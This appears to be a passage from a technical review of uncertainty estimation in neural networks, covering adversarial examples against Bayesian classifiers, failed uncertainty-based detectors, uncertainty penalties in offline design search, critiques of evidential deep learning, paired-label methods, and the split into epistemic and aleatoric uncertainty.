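An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a classifier confidently gives it the wrong label. A search for one doesn't have to try every input, because the slope of the network's output shows which small changes to the pixels will help. Gal and Smith compared such a search with random changes on synthetic images derived from three MNIST digits. Random noise changed an ordinary network's label for 3% of the test images, while a search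 for the most damaging change of the same maximum size changed it for 97%.

### Why a confident prediction keeps mutual information low

Mutual information can't exceed the predictive entropy, because the expected entropy that the formula subtracts is never negative. With a finite number of classes, each term −p ln p of an entropy is zero or positive, and so is any average of entropies. Therefore

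I(y; θ | x, D) ≤ H[p̄(y)]

With two classes, an averaged prediction of 0.9 therefore limits mutual information to 0.325 nats, one of 0.99 to 0.056 nats and one of 0.999 to 0.0079 nats. Smith and Gal point out what this means for adversarial examples. An attacker who pushes the averaged probability of a wrong class up to 0.99 has also pushed mutual information below 0.056 nats, without ever computing it. (For numerical outputs the bound can fail, because the entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative. The variance version has the same property, though, since disagreement is one of two non-negative parts of the total variance.)

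The bound also protects the classifier if the samples disagree, because high mutual information rules out a confident averaged prediction. For example, if half the posterior samples follow the brightness rule and half the shape rule, brightening a picture of an American tank under cloud only raises the averaged probability of "Soviet" to 0.5, with a mutual information of 0.693 nats. To get a confident "Soviet", the attacker must also change the tank's shape, which a person would notice. But if all the samples follow the brightness rule, brightening alone produces a confident wrong answer with a mutual information of zero.

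### Detectors that failed against a targeted attack

*Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning* (Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae, 2017) tested four kinds of approximate Bayesian network, including Monte Carlo dropout, on adversarially altered MNIST digits. The alterations fooled the networks, but mutual information and predictive entropy were both much higher than on unaltered digits. Random noise raised both measures in a similar way, which suggested that the networks treated adversarial images as far from the training data. Rawat and colleagues concluded that Bayesian networks could be used to detect such images. However, they used a weak attack that took a single step towards a wrong label and was not designed to keep uncertainty low.

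Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors against attackers who knew about them. One, proposed by Reuben Feinman and colleagues, runs a network repeatedly with different dropout masks and flags an image if the predictions vary too much. Against two weak attacks on MNIST, it flagged 96% of the altered images and fewer than 1% of the normal ones. Against a stronger attack that was not designed to evade the detector, it flagged 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

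The detector flagged 60% of the images in Carlini and Wagner's first attempt to evade it. They then looked for images that would get the same wrong label under every dropout mask, and 98% of these attempts succeeded. The first attempt alone would have made the detector look much better than it was.

The detector made the attacker's task harder. On MNIST, the average size of the alteration rose from 2.05 to 3.68 (measured as the distance between the original and altered images' pixel values), which is close to what a person can notice. On CIFAR-10, the average rose fivefold, but the alterations remained invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten defences they hadn't completely broken. The larger alterations fit the tank example, where making two different rules agree on the wrong answer takes a larger change than fooling one. But on MNIST, 90% of the altered images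 also fooled a second dropout network trained on different data, so separately trained networks can make many of the same mistakes.

### Low uncertainty far from the data

A network can be certain about an input that doesn't resemble any training image. Smith and Gal trained a second network to compress MNIST digits to two numbers and to turn any such pair back into an image, which let them map a dropout network's mutual information over a whole plane of images. The mutual information was reasonable near the training digits, but further away the map had "holes" where the dropout network was confident about images that were essentially nonsense, including one it labelled a 2.

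Gal and Smith drew the same kind of map for samples from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and found no such holes. They also showed that a search could exploit the holes in the dropout map. In a test with 15 images, about three quarters of the nonsense images the search found got a class probability above 0.9.

Combining dropout networks trained from different random starts filled some of the holes, as expected if each network covers only one region of the posterior. The combination gave limited protection against a strong attack on real digits. Using four networks instead of one reduced the attack's success rate from 37% to 26% when each pixel could change by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and from 91% to 79% when the limit was 0.175.

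Misplaced confidence can occur even without poor posterior samples. *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* (Grosse, Smith and colleagues, 2018) tests attacks on Gaussian process classifiers, which don't rely on sampled networks. The tasks were to recognize spam emails and to tell apart the members of two pairs of MNIST digits and two pairs of clothing items. For each input, the researchers looked for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label with a confidence of 0.95 and no more uncertainty than before. The paper reports a success rate of 100%, although the confidence often fell just short of the target, at about 0.948. Most of the altered images looked much like the originals.

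These inputs also misled Bayesian neural networks, which often misclassified them with low uncertainty. When the researchers instead used images designed to fool an ordinary network, the Bayesian networks generally had high uncertainty on the images they misclassified. The Gaussian processes' low uncertainty is less surprising because their variance usually measures distance from the training inputs, which a small alteration hardly changes.

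### Conditions for a model without adversarial examples

Gal and Smith asked what a model would need in order to have no adversarial examples at all. Their proof covers two classes and training data in which no input has both labels. It counts a prediction as confident if the probability of one class exceeds 1 − ε, for instance 0.9. The model must meet two conditions:

1. It fits the training labels perfectly and ignores every transformation that leaves the correct label unchanged, such as shifting a digit slightly to one side. In effect, it has then seen every transformed copy of every training input.
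2. Around each of these inputs is a small region where the model is confident. Everywhere outside these regions, mutual information exceeds the entropy of an ε to 1 − ε split, which is 0.325 nats for ε = 0.1.

The model never gives a confident wrong answer. Inside a region, its output is continuous and stays close to the training label, so the confident answer is the right one. Outside the regions, predictive entropy exceeds 0.325 nats because it is at least as high as mutual information, so the averaged probability must lie between 0.1 and 0.9.

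The first condition keeps the model useful. Gal and Smith illustrate this with two concentric spheres of points, one for each class. A model whose output doesn't change under rotation needs only one training point from each sphere to classify all the others. Without this invariance, a model that met the second condition would be safe but uncertain almost everywhere on the spheres.

They say that their proof doesn't show that such a model exists, and that approximate posteriors mainly fail the second condition, because their uncertainty doesn't rise fast enough away from the data. The holes in the dropout map are direct evidence of this. The first condition probably fails too. A change that people can't see doesn't alter the label they would give, so a network with all the right built-in properties would ignore it.

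The second condition is also stricter than necessary. It requires disagreement about every novel input, including those that all plausible hypotheses classify correctly, such as the exaggerated Soviet tank in bright sunshine. To meet the condition for that input, a model would have to include hypotheses that misclassify the tank.

To approximate the ideal, Gal and Smith attacked a network sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, using the synthetic digits. With changes of up to 0.2 per pixel, the attack changed 32% of the labels, compared with 23% for random noise and 97% for the attack on an ordinary network. Predictive entropy also rose. But the classifier averages predictions over posterior samples, while the attack used a new sample at every step and so never followed the slope of that average.

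### The claim that averaging cancels the slope

In *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) gave a theoretical reason why Bayesian networks might resist attacks that follow the gradient of the loss. Their theorem assumes very large, fully trained networks, unlimited data and a prior that favours no particular weights. Under these assumptions, the gradient averaged over the exact posterior is zero at almost every point where data can occur.

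In the proof, every network in the posterior fits all possible data perfectly, so its loss can slope only in directions that lead away from real inputs. For each network with such a slope, another network agrees with it on all the data and has the opposite slope. Both fit the data equally well, so they have the same posterior weight and their slopes cancel.

In the tank network, moving a sunny Soviet tank from (1, 1) to (1 + t, 1 − t) takes it off the line of training photographs. If w₁ + w₂ = 1, the output is 1 + t(w₁ − w₂). A single network with w₁ − w₂ = −2 switches to "American" once t exceeds 0.5. But across the posterior, w₁ − w₂ is as likely to be positive as negative, so the average output doesn't change. At t = 1, 76% of the networks still give "Soviet", and at t = 5, 56% do. The majority never switches, and the growing disagreement shows that the input is ambiguous.

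In a network with hidden layers, a zero slope at one point doesn't guarantee correct answers nearby. Carbone and colleagues also acknowledged that the theorem requires the exact posterior and unlimited data, but they expected considerable protection in practice. Their experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, appeared to confirm this. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) made the same claim.

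### "Attacking Bayes"

In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) checked the code behind several of these claims and found errors that had weakened the attacks. Carbone and colleagues' code averaged the gradients of the individual networks' losses instead of taking the gradient of the loss for the averaged prediction. It also applied the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, twice. Some scores were so large that the computed gradients were zero, which left the attack with no direction to follow.

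The corrections reduced the reported MNIST accuracy under a strong attack from 97.0% to 2.2% with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and from 93.8% to 0.07% with variational inference. Feng and colleagues dispute the claim that these networks showed the theorem's effect, but not the theorem itself.

They also found errors in Smith and Gal's experiment with photographs of cats and dogs. In the original results, mutual information distinguished altered photographs from others with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.73, depending on the attack, and predictive entropy did worse than chance. The code had cropped the noisy comparison images incorrectly, let information leak between images in the same batch, and applied the final step twice. With these errors fixed, detection was no better than chance, and mutual information had no advantage over predictive entropy.

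Feng and colleagues then ran their own tests on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table gives results for a small network on MNIST, where each pixel could change by up to 0.3. "Function-space inference" is a variational method that approximates the distribution over functions instead of weights. The last three columns measure how well predictive entropy identifies the bad half of a test set. The classifier rejects the most uncertain inputs first, and the score is its average accuracy on those that remain. A perfect detector would score 87.5%, random rejection would score 50%, and a detector that rejected all the good inputs first would score 12.5%.

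| Method | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, altered | Detection when the attack targets the label | Detection when it targets label and uncertainty | Detection of clothing altered to look certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 99.3% | 0.6% | 63.2% | 60.2% | 47.2% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.4% | 0.5% | 24.6% | 27.3% | 20.0% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 99.2% | 0.6% | 35.3% | 20.3% | 18.0% |
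| Function-space inference | 99.3% | 0.6% | 38.8% | 17.5% | 15.5% |
| One ordinary network | 99.3% | 1.1% | – | – | – |

None of the Bayesian methods protected the labels better than an ordinary network did. For the three approximations, even the attack that targeted only the label made the altered digits look more certain than the unaltered ones. This is expected, because the attack pushes the averaged prediction towards a confident wrong answer.

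Detection worked better with samples from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The score stayed above 50% on MNIST under both attacks, so "essentially completely fool" is too strong a description of the attacks' effect on this method. On Fashion-MNIST, the score fell to 47.7% under the attack on labels and to 41.3% under the attack that also targeted uncertainty. A more accurate posterior therefore helped, but not enough to make detection reliable. The network had only about 100,000 parameters, and Feng and colleagues leave open how larger networks would do with the same method.

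These new tests used predictive entropy because mutual information had shown no advantage on the cats and dogs. Low predictive entropy forces mutual information to be low, but most unaltered digits also have low mutual information, so the table doesn't show how well mutual information would have ranked the two groups.

### Choosing designs with an uncertainty penalty

The same problem can arise without an attacker. Suppose engineers have measured some designs and train an ensemble to predict the quality of others. In *offline optimization*, they must choose a new design from the existing measurements alone. If they pick the one with the highest predicted quality, they tend to pick one that the ensemble overrates. A common precaution is to maximize

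m(x) − λ s(x)

where m(x) is the ensemble's average prediction for design x, s(x) is the standard deviation of its members' predictions and λ sets the size of the penalty.

In a hypothetical set of three designs, design A resembles the measured ones. Design B is unusual, and the members disagree about it. Design C is also unusual, but all the members overrate it in the same way.

| Design | True quality | m | s | Score with λ = 1 | Score with λ = 2 | Score with λ = 10 |
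|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 2 | −22 |
| C | 1 | 9 | 0.2 | 8.8 | 8.6 | 7 |

If C weren't available, a penalty of 2 would correctly favour A over B. With C available, no penalty would make A the top choice, and a larger penalty increases C's lead over A. The penalty rules out designs on which the members make different errors, so the search selects one on which they make the same error.

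Searching more designs tends to select one with a larger shared error. Suppose all designs are equally good and the ensemble members always agree, so the disagreement penalty is zero for every design. If the members' shared error varies across designs with a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of ten designs is overrated by 1.5 on average, the highest of 1,000 by 3.2, and the highest of a million by 4.9.

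Feng and colleagues ran a similar search on images and reported the results in the last column of their table. They mixed digits with clothing images, which the digit classifier should reject, and altered the clothing images solely to lower the classifier's uncertainty about them. Before the alteration, the detection score was about 84% with every method. Afterwards, it fell to between 15% and 20% with the three approximations, so the classifier mostly rejected digits and kept clothing. With Hamiltonian Monte Carlo it fell to 47%, slightly worse than random rejection.

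Active learning also searches over inputs, but its mistakes are easier to correct. If a learner overestimates the mutual information of an input, it wastes one query, and the new label is added to the training set. A search for low uncertainty produces no such label unless someone builds the chosen design and measures it. Engineers can also score the design with new networks that were not used in the search. This takes less work than building the design, but separately trained networks often share an error. When Carlini and Wagner tried their altered digits on a second network, the error recurred for 90% of them.

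## Evidential deep learning and losses for second-order predictions

Measuring disagreement requires running each input through several sampled networks, and a deep ensemble also requires training them all. *Evidential deep learning* aims to estimate epistemic uncertainty with one network in one pass. The network makes a *second-order prediction*, a probability distribution over the possible label probabilities. An ordinary prediction gives heads a probability of 0.5 for both the fair coin and the coin of unknown bias, but a second-order prediction can distinguish them by putting all its weight on 0.5 for the fair coin and spreading it evenly from 0 to 1 for the other.

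The training data contain only labels and no examples of the distributions the network has to predict. Much of the debate about the method is over whether any loss can train the network to predict the right spread from labels alone.

### Evidence as a count of labels

The standard version for classification comes from a 2018 paper by Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, set out how it works. For each of K classes, the network outputs a number eₖ of zero or more, the *evidence* for that class. From these numbers one computes

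αₖ = eₖ + 1,  S = Σ αₖ,  u = K/S

The αₖ are the parameters of a *Dirichlet distribution*, a distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. The predicted probability of class k is αₖ/S, and u is the uncertainty. Evidence works like a count of labels. If a Bayesian learner started from a uniform prior and saw eₖ labels of each class k for the same input, its posterior would be this Dirichlet distribution.

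With two classes, the results look like this. Mutual information here is between the label and its unknown probability, in nats.

| Evidence for "Soviet" and "American" | Predicted probability of "Soviet" | Uncertainty u | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.193 |
| 8 and 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.042 |
| 49 and 49 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.005 |

The first row represents the coin of unknown bias, and the last represents a nearly fair coin. Liu and colleagues show that mutual information is about (K − 1)/(2S) when S is large, so it then ranks inputs much as u does.

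This scheme can't represent the two-hypothesis example, which needs half the weight at 0 and half at 1. A Dirichlet distribution whose parameters are all at least 1 can't peak at both ends. For two classes, its mutual information never exceeds the 0.193 nats in the first row, while the sunny American tank should get 0.693. The network can indicate that it has no evidence about the tank, but not that two rules make conflicting, confident predictions about it.

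Sensoy and colleagues' loss has two parts. The first is the average squared error between the actual label and label probabilities drawn from the predicted distribution. The second is a *regularizer* that penalizes certainty, equal to λ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the predicted distribution to the uniform one.

*Prior networks*, which Malinin and Gales proposed in 2018, learn from explicit targets instead. For a familiar training input, the target is a Dirichlet distribution with a large parameter for the correct class, typically 101 or 1,001, and 1 for every other class. For unfamiliar inputs, which the designers must also supply, the target is the uniform distribution. A prior network could therefore learn to be uncertain about American tanks in sunshine if the designers included pictures of them among the unfamiliar inputs, but they would have to notice the problem first.

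For numerical outputs, Amini and colleagues introduced *deep evidential regression* in 2020. The network outputs four numbers, γ, ν, α and β, that define a distribution over the mean and variance of the answer. The predicted value is γ, the expected noise variance is β/(α − 1), and the epistemic variance is the noise variance divided by ν. A smaller ν therefore means more uncertainty about the mean.

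### Why single labels don't determine the spread

Let Q be the second-order prediction for an input and L(p, y) the loss of an ordinary prediction p when the label is y. Most classification methods, including Sensoy and colleagues', average the loss over Q. If the labels for this input occur with frequencies q, the average loss is

E_{p∼Q}[R(p)],  where R(p) = Σ q(y) L(p, y)

This expression is an average of R(p) weighted by Q, so it is linear in Q and can't be lower than the smallest R(p). A Q that puts all its weight on the p with the smallest R(p) therefore minimizes the loss. For squared error and logarithmic loss, that p is q, so the best second-order prediction is a point mass at the observed frequencies, with no epistemic uncertainty.

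Suppose a coin lands heads seven times in ten tosses. With a uniform prior, the Bayesian posterior is a beta distribution with parameters 8 and 4, and its average logarithmic loss is 0.655. A point mass at the posterior mean of 2/3 has a loss of 0.613, and a point mass at 0.7 has a loss of 0.611. Minimising this loss would therefore lead to complete certainty about the probability of heads after ten tosses. It would also lead to certainty that the coin always lands heads after a single toss that lands heads.

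Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) proved this in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*. A Dirichlet distribution reaches a point mass only when its parameters are infinite, so the parameters also never converge during training. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) trained small networks this way without a regularizer, and the parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data.

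Other methods average the prediction first and then compute the loss, L(E_{p∼Q}[p], y), so Q affects the loss only through its mean. Dirichlet parameters of (0.7, 0.3), (7, 3) and (700, 300) all give a mean of 0.7 for the first class, and therefore the same loss. Jürgens and colleagues found that these parameters varied widely when they trained networks repeatedly on the same data from different random starts.

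Deep evidential regression also averages first, and has a similar tie. In the earlier example of estimating a tank's weight, the variance was 34 squared tonnes, with 25 from disagreement and 9 from noise. Setting ν to 0.36 gives that split. Setting ν to 2.78 and adjusting β to match swaps the two amounts without changing the predicted distribution of the weight. Amini and colleagues add a penalty of λ|y − γ|(2ν + α), which breaks the tie in favour of the smallest possible ν. This assigns nearly all the variance to the epistemic part, whatever its real source.

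A different loss might avoid both problems. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) looked for a *strictly proper* one, meaning that a learner who holds the second-order belief Q gets the lowest expected loss by predicting Q and nothing else. Logarithmic loss has this property for ordinary predictions. A short argument shows that no second-order loss based on single labels can have it. If the learner's belief is Q and it predicts Q′, its expected loss is

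E_{p∼Q}[Σ p(y) L₂(Q′, y)] = Σ p̄(y) L₂(Q′, y)

where p̄ is the mean of Q and L₂ is any second-order loss. The right side depends on the belief only through its mean. Certainty that a coin is fair and an even split between "always heads" and "always tails" have the same mean, so every prediction has the same expected loss under both beliefs. No loss can make one prediction the only best choice for the first belief and another the only best choice for the second. A loss can still be proper in the weaker sense that no other prediction does better than the true belief. The squared error of the averaged prediction is an example, but it leaves the spread undetermined.

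### What the regularizer determines

With the regularizer, the point mass is no longer optimal, and the loss resembles the variational objective for Bayesian inference. If a single penalty with λ = 1 were added to the total logarithmic loss over a series of coin tosses, the best Q would be the exact posterior. But evidential training adds a penalty for each example. Bengs and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that the prior's influence therefore doesn't fade as the training set grows.

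Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out where such training leads. They showed that several losses with different justifications, including the one for a later version of prior networks, pull the network towards the same target. With a uniform prior and logarithmic loss, it is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters

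αₖ = 1 + qₖ/λ

so S = K + 1/λ. A Bayesian learner that had seen N labels for the input would have αₖ = 1 + N·qₖ. The evidential network therefore has the uncertainty of a learner that has seen exactly 1/λ labels, whatever the real number. For two classes and λ = 0.01, u is 0.02 after ten labels and after ten million. Changing λ to 0.1 raises it to 0.17.

The expected entropy, which should measure the randomness of the labels, also depends on λ. For a fair coin it should be 0.693 nats, but the target gives 0.688 with λ = 0.01 and 0.553 with λ = 1.

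The formula assumes that the network is flexible enough to match the target everywhere and that training finds the optimum. Sensoy and colleagues' squared-error loss has no such simple formula, but its target doesn't depend on the amount of data either. Shen and colleagues checked the prediction by training several evidential methods on samples of different sizes. Test accuracy rose with more data, but the average mutual information on test inputs hardly changed.

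They also found a mistake in two of the 2022 proofs, which took the entropy of a point mass to be zero when it is minus infinity. Bengs and colleagues had claimed that a small enough positive λ still leads to a point mass. This is false, because every positive λ prevents the uncertainty from vanishing, not just a large one, as they had claimed. The simulation in the 2022 paper appears to contradict this, since for λ of 0.1 or more the spread shrank steadily between 10 and 100,000 tosses. But the reported values match a single penalty on the whole series of tosses, in which case the spread should shrink.

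Jürgens and colleagues compared evidential networks with a *reference distribution*, the predictions of an ordinary network retrained on 100 fresh samples of the data. In their simulation, the probability of one label varied smoothly with a single input, and the training inputs covered only half of the range. Without a regularizer, the networks that averaged the loss were almost certain everywhere. With λ = 0.01 they were less certain, but their uncertainty was still far from the reference, especially in the half without data. Other values of λ made little difference. Jürgens and colleagues describe the regularizer as setting an "uncertainty budget", a total amount of uncertainty for the training inputs that depends on λ.

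Like the bootstrap, this reference is a poor standard for ambiguity, because new samples of the army's photographs would still show no American tanks in sunny weather.

For inputs outside the training data, losses that use no unfamiliar examples set no target, so the evidence depends on how the network extrapolates. Suppose a network classifies by brightness and matches the target for λ = 0.01. For a sunny Soviet tank, its parameters are 101 for "Soviet" and 1 for "American". A sunny American tank is equally bright, so it gets the same parameters, with a probability of 0.99 for the wrong label and an uncertainty of 0.02. A single network represents only one hypothesis, in this case that brightness determines the label, and widening its output distribution doesn't add a competing hypothesis.

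### What evidential networks are still good for

Users often need scores only to rank inputs. To detect unfamiliar inputs, for example, a score needs to be higher for them than for familiar ones, whatever its absolute size. Jürgens and colleagues acknowledge this and think it probably explains why evidential networks do well on such tasks.

Shen and colleagues explain evidential networks more specifically, as detectors that work much like energy-based models. Evidential training makes S large on familiar inputs, about 1/λ, and some versions also push it down to K on examples of unfamiliar ones. Energy-based models, an established type of detector, learn almost the same thing without a Dirichlet distribution. If this explanation is right, a smaller λ should improve detection by widening the gap in S between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. It did so for networks trained on CIFAR-10 with λ between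 0.0001 and 0.1. A Bayesian interpretation gives no reason to expect the weakest available prior to always work best. Under Shen and colleagues' explanation, u measures novelty and has the same strengths and weaknesses for finding ambiguous inputs as the distance scores discussed earlier.

They remedy this by bringing back the multiple networks, but only for training. They train several ordinary networks on random subsets of the data, then train one evidential network to match the distribution of those networks' predictions, which is called *distillation*. The evidential network now has real second-order targets, so the impossibility result doesn't apply. In their tests, distilled networks were generally better than the other evidential methods at detecting unfamiliar inputs and the classifier's own mistakes, especially on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The mutual information also fell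 with more data, as it should. Prediction still takes a single pass, but training takes as much computation as training an ensemble plus one more network.

Distillation can pass on only the disagreement that the original networks have, and the Dirichlet shape distorts some of it. If half the networks give "Soviet" a probability of 0.9 and half give it 0.1, the best-fitting Dirichlet distribution has both parameters equal to about 0.65. Its mutual information is 0.26 nats, compared with 0.368 nats for the original networks.

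Other researchers have kept the single network and revised the loss. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) addresses a separate defect in which gradients vanish where a network outputs zero evidence, so the network can't learn from the examples it most needs to learn from. Fixing this helps training, but single labels still carry no information about the spread.

Liu and colleagues offer the fullest defence on Bayesian grounds. They interpret evidence as a pseudo-count in a generalized form of Bayes' rule, in which each label can count for more or less than one observation. Several variants of the method then correspond to different choices of prior, weight and loss, and their own version performs about as well as existing ones or better. But they accept that the uncertainty, which they call "distributional uncertainty", doesn't fall to zero with unlimited data.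 They separate it from uncertainty about the network's parameters, which the method ignores because it uses a single setting of them. This describes the network's output coherently but concedes the critics' main point, because parameter uncertainty is what would show whether other networks fit the data equally well.

Two other papers accept the criticism. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which estimates the relevance of items from people's clicks, uses evidential learning as a heuristic. It combines a regularizer with early stopping to end training before the distribution collapses to a point, so the amount of uncertainty depends partly on when training stops. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) argues that existing second-order methods lack principled foundations and derives a new training objective from possibility theory, an alternative to probability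 for representing insufficient knowledge.

### Two labels for each input

The impossibility argument depends on having one label per input. Suppose a network can't tell the photographs in some group apart and gives each a 0.5 probability of being labelled "Soviet". The photographs might all be so blurred that experts label them at random, or half might clearly show Soviet tanks and half clearly show American ones. With one label per photograph, either case produces an even mix of labels.

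Two independent labels for each photograph distinguish the blurred group from the clear one. In the blurred group, the pairs Soviet–Soviet, Soviet–American, American–Soviet and American–American each occur a quarter of the time. In the clear group, the two labels always agree. Single labels determine only the group's average of p, a photograph's true probability of being labelled "Soviet". Pairs also determine the average of p², and therefore the variance of p.

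Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turned this into a training method. The network predicts the first label from the input, then predicts the second label from the input and the first label together. They compare this to a student who peeks at someone else's answer, which helps only if the student doesn't already know it. For a label y, the measure of uncertainty is

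V = p(y₁ = y) × [p(y₂ = y | y₁ = y) − p(y₁ = y)]

For the blurred photographs, seeing the first label doesn't change the second prediction, so V is 0. For the clear ones, seeing the first label raises the probability of the same label from 0.5 to 1, so V is 0.25. If half the photographs have a true probability of 0.9 and half 0.1, the probability of the same label rises to 0.82 and V is 0.16. The variance of the true probabilities is also 0.16, because each differs from the predicted 0.5 by 0.4.

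The training loss is the ordinary logarithmic loss on pairs. Johnson and colleagues proved that if the pair predictions are calibrated, V equals the average squared gap between the predicted and true probabilities, taken over inputs that receive the same prediction. This holds even if the network fits the data poorly or the true rule is not among its hypotheses. In their illustration with plentiful data, an ensemble and a Gaussian process gave low uncertainty in a region they fitted badly, while an evidential network gave high uncertainty in a region it fitted well. The pair method's uncertainty matched the real error in both regions. On CIFAR-10 images with labels from several people, its variance estimates were better calibrated than those of the existing methods Johnson and colleagues tested.

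Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, extended the idea from pairs of labels to any number. A predictor is *higher-order calibrated* if, for each group of inputs that receive the same second-order prediction, the true label distributions, taken together, match that prediction. Predictive entropy then splits into expected entropy, which is the average true randomness of the labels in the group, and mutual information, which is the average divergence of the true label distributions from their mean. The same test can check the split claimed by an ensemble or Bayesian network against real labels.

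No finite number of labels per photograph, k, reveals the whole distribution, but each extra label adds detail. Suppose half the photographs in one group have a true probability of 0.9 and half 0.1, while in another group 32% have a probability of 0, 36% have 0.5 and 32% have 1. The variance is 0.16 in both groups, so two labels per photograph can't distinguish them. Three can't either, but four can. The mutual information is 0.368 nats in the first group and 0.444 in the second. Ahdritz and colleagues show that two labels are enough for measuring uncertainty by variance instead of entropy. They can also add the calibration to an existing classifier by grouping inputs with similar predictions and learning the mixture within each group. The number of examples this takes grows like the number of classes to the power k, which is a factor of 10,000 for ten classes and four labels.

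These guarantees hold on average over inputs from the same source as the labelled pairs, so they don't extend to the American tank in sunshine. Experts would agree on every photograph in the army's collection. A network that classifies by brightness would predict that agreement correctly and be perfectly calibrated on pairs. It would also predict two "Soviet" labels for an American tank in sunshine, and V would be zero. Paired labels separate noise from distinctions that the network misses within its data, but they can't determine which of two rules to apply to a kind of input missing from the data.

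Ahdritz and colleagues note that for some tasks it's impossible to get a second label. A patient's health outcome, for example, happens only once. But when designers train a small network to imitate a large one, they can get as many labels per input as they want from the large network.

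## Whether uncertainty divides into epistemic and aleatoric parts

With two labels for each input, designers can check how much of a classifier's uncertainty comes from randomness in the labels. Most datasets have only one label per input, so researchers usually take both parts of the uncertainty from the formula for mutual information, rearranged as a sum:

predictive entropy = expected entropy + mutual information

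Mutual information is defined as the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the expected entropy, so the two parts add up to the total for any posterior. On the standard interpretation, expected entropy is the aleatoric part, which no amount of data could remove, and mutual information is the epistemic part, which enough data would remove. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the usual reason, which is that fixing a hypothesis removes all uncertainty about which hypothesis is right, so any entropy left in its prediction must be aleatoric. Since nobody knows which hypothesis is right, one averages that entropy over the posterior.

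In a widely cited computer vision paper that Young quotes, Kendall and Gal (2017) define epistemic uncertainty as "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data". Hüllermeier and Waegeman organize their survey around the same criterion. An engineer who adopts this criterion would collect more labels where mutual information is high and accept the uncertainty where expected entropy is high.

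### Ignorance and conflict

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, list properties that they think measures of total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should have. The properties concern a second-order distribution Q, such as a learner's posterior over a coin's probability of heads:

1. None of the three measures is ever negative.
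2. Epistemic uncertainty is zero when Q puts all its weight on one value.
3. Epistemic and total uncertainty are highest when Q is uniform.
4. Epistemic and total uncertainty rise when Q spreads out around the same mean. (In a weaker version, they don't fall.)
5. Aleatoric and total uncertainty rise, or at least don't fall, when Q keeps its shape but moves towards even odds.
6. Epistemic uncertainty doesn't change when Q keeps its shape but moves.

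Mutual information lacks the third property. It is 0.193 nats for the coin of unknown bias, where Q is uniform, and 0.693 for the sunny American tank, where Q has half its weight at 0 and half at 1. The tank's value is higher because one label would settle its case, while one toss reveals little about the coin's bias. Wimmer and colleagues object that a uniform Q is supposed to represent complete ignorance, while a learner with only two candidates left knows a great deal. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses and not ignorance. That is a fair description, but it isn't a defect in a measure of ambiguity, because ambiguity is a conflict between hypotheses.

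Mutual information also lacks the sixth property. When Q is uniform between 0.3 and 0.7, mutual information is 0.027 nats, and when the same interval moves to between 0.6 and 1, it is 0.047. (The paper's example moves the interval to between 0.45 and 0.85 and reports that the value doubles from 0.04 to 0.08 bits, but the second figure should be 0.043.) This dependence on location is reasonable, because moving from a probability of 0.95 to 0.99 makes the less likely label five times rarer, while a move of the same size near 0.5 hardly changes how often either label occurs.

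The paper also wrongly claims that mutual information lacks the fourth property. If Q spreads out around the same mean, the averaged prediction and its entropy stay the same. The expected entropy falls because entropy is concave, so mutual information rises. The paper's example doesn't test this property, because the mean changes from 0.7 to 0.5.

The strict version of the fourth property contradicts the third. Spreading the uniform distribution's weight outwards to 0 and 1, without changing the mean, produces the tank's distribution. The fourth property therefore requires more epistemic uncertainty for the tank than for the coin of unknown bias, but the third allows no distribution to have more than the uniform one.

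A more serious criticism of the sum itself is that expected entropy is an average over the learner's beliefs, not the real randomness of the labels. For the coin of unknown bias, expected entropy is 0.5 nats whether the coin is fair, with a real entropy of 0.693 nats, or always lands heads, with a real entropy of 0. Expected entropy can therefore be lower or higher than the real value.

Wimmer and colleagues add a general argument against any such sum. A learner with no data should have the highest possible total and epistemic uncertainty. If both are measured on the same scale, their difference is zero, even when the labels are partly random. Subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty could then give, at best, a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty. This argument assumes the third property, so it has no force for someone who rejects it.

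Their experiments used ensembles of ten networks and a Laplace approximation, trained on between 1% and 100% of MNIST or CIFAR-10. In three of four cases, the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty started high and fell as data were added, even though the randomness of the labels doesn't depend on how many of them a network has seen. In another test, classifiers learned to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and then had to label shapes that were almost square. The ensemble's added uncertainty was mostly aleatoric, while the Laplace approximation's was mostly epistemic.

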